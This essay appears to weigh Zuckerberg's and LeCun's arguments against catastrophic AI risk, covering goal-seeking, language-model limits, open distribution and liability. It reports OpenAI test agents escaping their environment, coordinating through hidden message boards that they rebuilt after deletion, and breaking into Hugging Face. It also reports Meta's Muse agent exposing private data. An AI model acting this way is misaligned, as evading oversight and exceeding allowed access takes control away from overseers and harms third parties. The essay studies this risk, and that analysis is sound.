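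Suppose a truck driver finds an unsigned note beside a bridge that says not to cross, because the bridge can carry ten tonnes and the truck weighs twelve. The driver can check both figures by reading the sign on the bridge and weighing the truck. If they are right, crossing is a bad idea, even if the note came from the owner of a nearby ferry who profits when trucks avoid the bridge.

Who makes an argument matters more when readers can't check its claims or tell what it leaves out. Zuckerberg's writing has examples of both problems. Only people inside Meta know why it delayed its Muse agent. His essay describes what Meta's Louisiana data center has done for local teachers, but ThePrint points out that it doesn't mention that the windfall will probably end when construction does. Most of what he and LeCun argue about catastrophic risk is easier to check.

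### Whether AI would seek control without being designed to

LeCun and Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that intelligence does not by itself create goals and that machines never evolved a drive to dominate, so they will seek control only if somebody designs them to.

People with no stake in Meta also find this argument persuasive, including Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers two different things: the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self, and the narrow targets that programmers give to software. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls intelligence a "contraption of gadgets" for pursuing particular goals in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* in Popular Science. He sees no reason to expect intelligence to turn into a general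 will to power.

The best answer to the skeptical arguments is still Stuart Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off only so that it can finish its errand. If Russell is right, a designer can produce such a machine just by giving it an ordinary goal and forgetting to rule out the bad ways of reaching it.

LeCun's reply has become more detailed since he argued with Russell. In a July 2025 conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson (Digital Watch, *Steering the future of AI*, 2025), he said that future systems would pursue objectives within guardrails that their design forced them to obey. He put the chance of such a system doing something dangerous at about the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. But he also said that designing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". This is a considerable concession, because he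 had originally argued that machines would be safe unless someone made them domineering, and his newer argument makes their safety depend on engineers solving that problem. His jetliner comparison also took a risk figure from an industry that had spent decades learning from crashes and applied it to machines that did not exist.

Thompson objected that governments regulate aircraft heavily and AI hardly at all. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already need official approval, and that chatbots can do little harm and so don't need it. He also expected to build machines as smart as a rat or a cat before building one as smart as a person, which would give engineers time to learn.

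OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment. Their escape counts against the claim that AI will cause trouble only if it has a built-in drive. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part. Platformer adds that they coordinated through secret message boards, which they rebuilt after OpenAI found and deleted them. Nobody designed the agents to do this, and they don't seem to have wanted power, since they were looking for the answers to a test. Their behavior is close to what Russell predicted. Boudry could fairly say that they had no sense of self and no wish to dominate anyone, but Russell never said that they would need either.

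LeCun can reply that these were language models, which he thinks are hard to control because a prompt is "a very weak specification" of what the user wants. That is consistent with his other views. But the companies are running language models, and an unfinished design, however safe, does not protect anyone from them.

Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* reported LeCun's earlier, simpler answer, which he gave the BBC in 2023: an advanced AI would run "on a data center somewhere with an off switch". OpenAI's agents show that a switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. The argument is also much weaker for the open models LeCun favors than for closed ones, since nobody can switch off every downloaded copy.

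### Whether language models can reach human level

Another reason LeCun is not worried is that he thinks today's language models are not on the way to human-level intelligence. He told Thompson that they cannot understand the physical world, remember things over time, reason, or plan. He said a language model does the same amount of computing for every word it produces, while people think longer about harder questions. It also learns from much poorer material than a child does. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in as much information through the eyes as the largest models have from all the public text on the internet.

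Many academics agreed with the conclusion, at least recently. In early 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

One of LeCun's premises is that a language model does a fixed amount of computing per word. That may be true, but a model can do more computing by writing more words before it answers. A model that writes out 10,000 words of working does about a thousand times as much computing as one that answers in ten. LeCun told Thompson that people do most of their thinking without writing anything down, using a mental model of the situation, but he made an exception for mathematics, "which is a special case, or perhaps coding".

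That exception became important in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes fun of "stochastic parrots", a 2021 phrase that dismissed language models as machines for repeating text. At a dinner the night before the news, someone asked him whether such a proof was still several years away, and he advised them not to be sure.

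Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that language models will lead to general intelligence, called the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis "truly, genuinely amazing" but said people had misread it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the model for months, and argues that a true general intelligence would not have needed the help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that one week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

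The proof does not refute LeCun's claims about the physical world, and he made an exception for mathematics himself. But it is now hard to maintain that language models can't reason to any useful depth. The exception also matters more than he allowed, because AI research and computer hacking consist largely of mathematics and code. A system could be very dangerous in both fields without understanding the world as well as a cat does. So even if LeCun is right that language models will never match people in every area, they are not necessarily safe.

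His claim could become true by definition. He told Thompson that something would eventually reach human-level intelligence, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He also thought this might happen within a decade, though not in less than five years. In 2016 he had put any danger decades away, so his reassurance now depends much more on engineers getting the design right.

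### Whether wide distribution is safer than concentration

Few people dispute Zuckerberg's premise that no single AI could serve everyone's conflicting values. In Meta's essay, he argues that people with their own agents would keep one another in check. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, he says that a single person with superintelligent hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, people would use them to repair every system.

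Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are probably the best supporters of this view who have no stake in Meta. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they oppose limiting powerful AI to a few approved organizations because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points that could fail. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks. Tech Policy Press' *No, Zuckerberg, the future is not just for individuals* also rejects a single central superintelligence, as Zuckerberg does, but points out that billions of personal agents would still depend on infrastructure owned by a handful of companies.

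The lawyer example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A trial has two sides, a judge and a right of appeal, and an attack has none of these. Suppose a billion people have capable agents and one in a million, or 1,000 people, would use theirs to try to kill many people. If the defenders, with all their own agents, stop 99 percent of these attackers, ten still succeed. Society can survive ten successful frauds, but not necessarily ten engineered pandemics. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two kinds of harm doesn't depend on them.

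Zuckerberg replies that the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals and sometimes "more advanced models as well", and that governments can control dangerous materials more easily than knowledge. He also notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done much damage. These points are reasonable, but if people are safe because the authorities have better AI than everyone else, their safety depends partly on AI being unequally distributed.

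Zuckerberg's essay contains a harder problem for his theory. He accepts that an AI system improving itself might produce 100 times as much intelligence per unit of electricity. A lab with such a system and only 1 percent of the world's computing power would have the equivalent of 100 units, against 99 for everybody else combined. Handing out agents would not preserve a balance of power against such a lab. Zuckerberg hopes that several labs would reach this stage at around the same time, and he says that competitors copy innovations within months, but it is unclear whether that would be fast enough.

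Research on open models supports neither side very firmly. In "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They found too little research to assess this risk for most kinds of misuse. Joelle Pineau, who then ran Meta's research laboratory, co-wrote the paper, so it is not wholly independent of Meta.

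O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in "Deep Ignorance", tested a way to make open models safer. They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, then tried to teach the finished models what they had missed. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training. That is encouraging, because restoring missing knowledge is much harder than training away a model's refusals. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and a determined attacker with a search tool might put it there.

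Zuckerberg cites Hugging Face as evidence that open models can help with defense. He says the company relied on widely available models to patch its vulnerabilities during recent security incidents. This supports his argument, though it is only one case. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, which supports his warning about labs that keep powerful models to themselves. The break-in also shows that the labs can't yet reliably control the kind of agent he wants everyone to have.

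Very few people now have their own AI agent. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that fewer than 3 percent of American households pay for AI tools, and that the many people who use free ones seldom give agents long tasks. Zuckerberg describes a world in which everyone has equally capable AI, but he says much less about the years before that, when criminals may learn to use it faster than hospitals and town councils.

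Zuckerberg also compares only two futures, one in which a few people control superintelligence and one in which everybody has it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute prefers a third. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), he said that Meta's path led to "human replacement and disempowerment", and that scientific breakthroughs could come from AI tools that people can control. Perhaps no government could enforce such a choice, but Zuckerberg would still need to show that, even if he proved that distribution is better than monopoly.

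### Whether competition and liability are enough

In the September post, Zuckerberg argued that customers would not want agents that are "misaligned with them and that don't do what they ask". He said trust and alignment were therefore starting to separate good AI products from bad ones, and that any lab "that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind." He added that labs face heavy liability for harm, and cited Meta's delay of Muse as an example of a company slowing down for safety without first asking others to do the same.

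His best-known supporter is Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to 澎湃新闻's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026), Huang regards AI safety as an engineering problem that needs no new laws. Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell chips, agree with part of the argument. They expect that AI its owners can't control will usually be too unreliable to make business sense. But they also want governments to strengthen companies' reasons for keeping control.

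OpenAI's conduct in August gives the argument some support. According to Platformer, the company thought a new model called Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it paused some of its internal uses of the model, though no rival had agreed to slow down with it. But by then, OpenAI's agents had already broken into another company.

The argument is weakest where the people harmed are not customers. In an invented example, a company can release a model now, or spend a month fixing it and lose $100 million in business. Without the fix, there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $500 million and the fix is clearly worth the delay. But if the company would have to pay only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by releasing the model immediately.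 It has a financial incentive to wait only if it expects to pay more than a fifth of the damage.

Good liability law would make a company pay for all the harm it causes. This works for accidents up to a certain size, and it is a serious argument against people who think companies have no reason to be careful. But a company can't pay out more than it has, and a catastrophe on the scale that worries Russell or Bengio might leave no one to sue. Victims may also struggle to prove which model hurt them. Courts are slow too. Meta, for example, agreed in 2026 to settle claims about harm to teenagers that its own staff had been measuring since at least 2022.

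Customer demand doesn't solve this either. It rewards agents that do what their users ask, which doesn't make those agents safe for everyone else. A thief who wants to empty other people's bank accounts also wants an obedient agent.

Competition can also work against safety, as Zuckerberg had explained a month earlier. He wrote that once AI can improve itself, any lab that doesn't devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement "will inherently fall behind", and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". If labs fall behind both by neglecting alignment and by declining to let AI improve itself, it is not clear which pressure will be stronger. He proposes that labs use most of their computing power to serve people, but by his own account a lab that did too little self-improvement would fall behind. He also wrote that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving system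 showed signs of harmful behavior. 澎湃新闻 reports that Altman, speaking on the day of the September post, said safety should come before new features but conceded that competition might prevent companies from putting it first.

According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Amodei said that day that even if AI stopped improving, companies were using only 5 or 10 percent of its possible value. If he is right, a slowdown would harm society much less than it would harm a company trying to catch up, and Zuckerberg's argument covers only the harm to the company.

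### What happened after the Muse delay

Outsiders can't confirm that Meta delayed Muse for safety, because products may be late for many reasons and the company has an incentive to mention the most flattering one. But they can look at how the agent behaved after its release. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) covered the 8 September launch, which was for adults only. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), which drew on internal posts by Meta employees, reported that people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November.

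One employee was using Muse to check fishing weather and tide times when it sent him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it, and feared that the details were someone else's. Others received messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. Another employee got a reminder to answer her sister on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and wrote that it seemed like "an extreme privacy violation". A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

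These posts don't prove that Muse leaked anyone's data or that Meta lied about the delay. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented the bank balances too, and the agent might have been much worse without the delay. But the posts do count against the idea that customers will punish an unsafe product, because Muse was one of the fastest-growing apps on record while the complaints were circulating inside Meta. Customers can react only to problems they know about, and they learned of these from reporters. The sister on Signal wasn't a customer, and somebody else's agent read her message even though she had chosen an encrypted service.

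Zuckerberg's post offers a partial remedy. He said Meta already used independent evaluators, and he called for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. Kitson reads this as a dig at Anthropic, which critics accuse of favoring evaluators close to it. The proposal is sensible whatever he meant by it, and it implies that a company's own incentives are not quite enough.

### Independent skeptics and surveys of researchers

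Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no tie to Meta's business, reject much of the case for catastrophic risk. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and institutions were slow to adopt them. They argue that a new ability in the laboratory is not the same as power in the world, and that companies have many ways to control AI besides giving it the right goals, such as monitoring it and limiting its access. They think policymakers should prepare for several possible futures and avoid drastic measures aimed at superintelligence.

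Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do have reputations to protect. They wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so it would be awkward for them to announce that AI works as advertised. But Meta doesn't pay them to be skeptical of AI risk. People can clearly reach that view without sharing Meta's commercial interest, though that doesn't settle how Zuckerberg reached it.

The events of 2026 only partly fit their position. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the sort of laboratory success that they say need not change society quickly, and the Cato Institute's figure for paying households fits their account of slow adoption. The escape of OpenAI's agents fits less well, because those agents did their damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them, and so slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face.

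Doubts about language models don't always go with doubts about risk. Marcus thinks the technology is overrated, yet he testified alongside Altman before the United States Senate in 2023 and called for regulation. LeCun's two main claims are easy to conflate because he holds both, but other people accept only one.

Surveys don't clearly show whether industry and academic researchers differ about the risk of catastrophe. In the largest, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a one in ten chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Those figures combine academic and industry researchers. They are also three years old, and the researchers who chose to answer may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not.

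Even a careful comparison by employer would be hard to interpret. "Industry" includes both Meta and Anthropic, whose employees signed the July statement on pacing AI in very different numbers, so the industry average could match the university average even if firms differed greatly. People also choose employers partly based on what they already believe.

Experts' familiarity with the arguments for AI risk may shape their views as much as their employer does. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree about existential risk. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, and the people least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out. LeCun knows about instrumental convergence, since he debated it with Russell in public.
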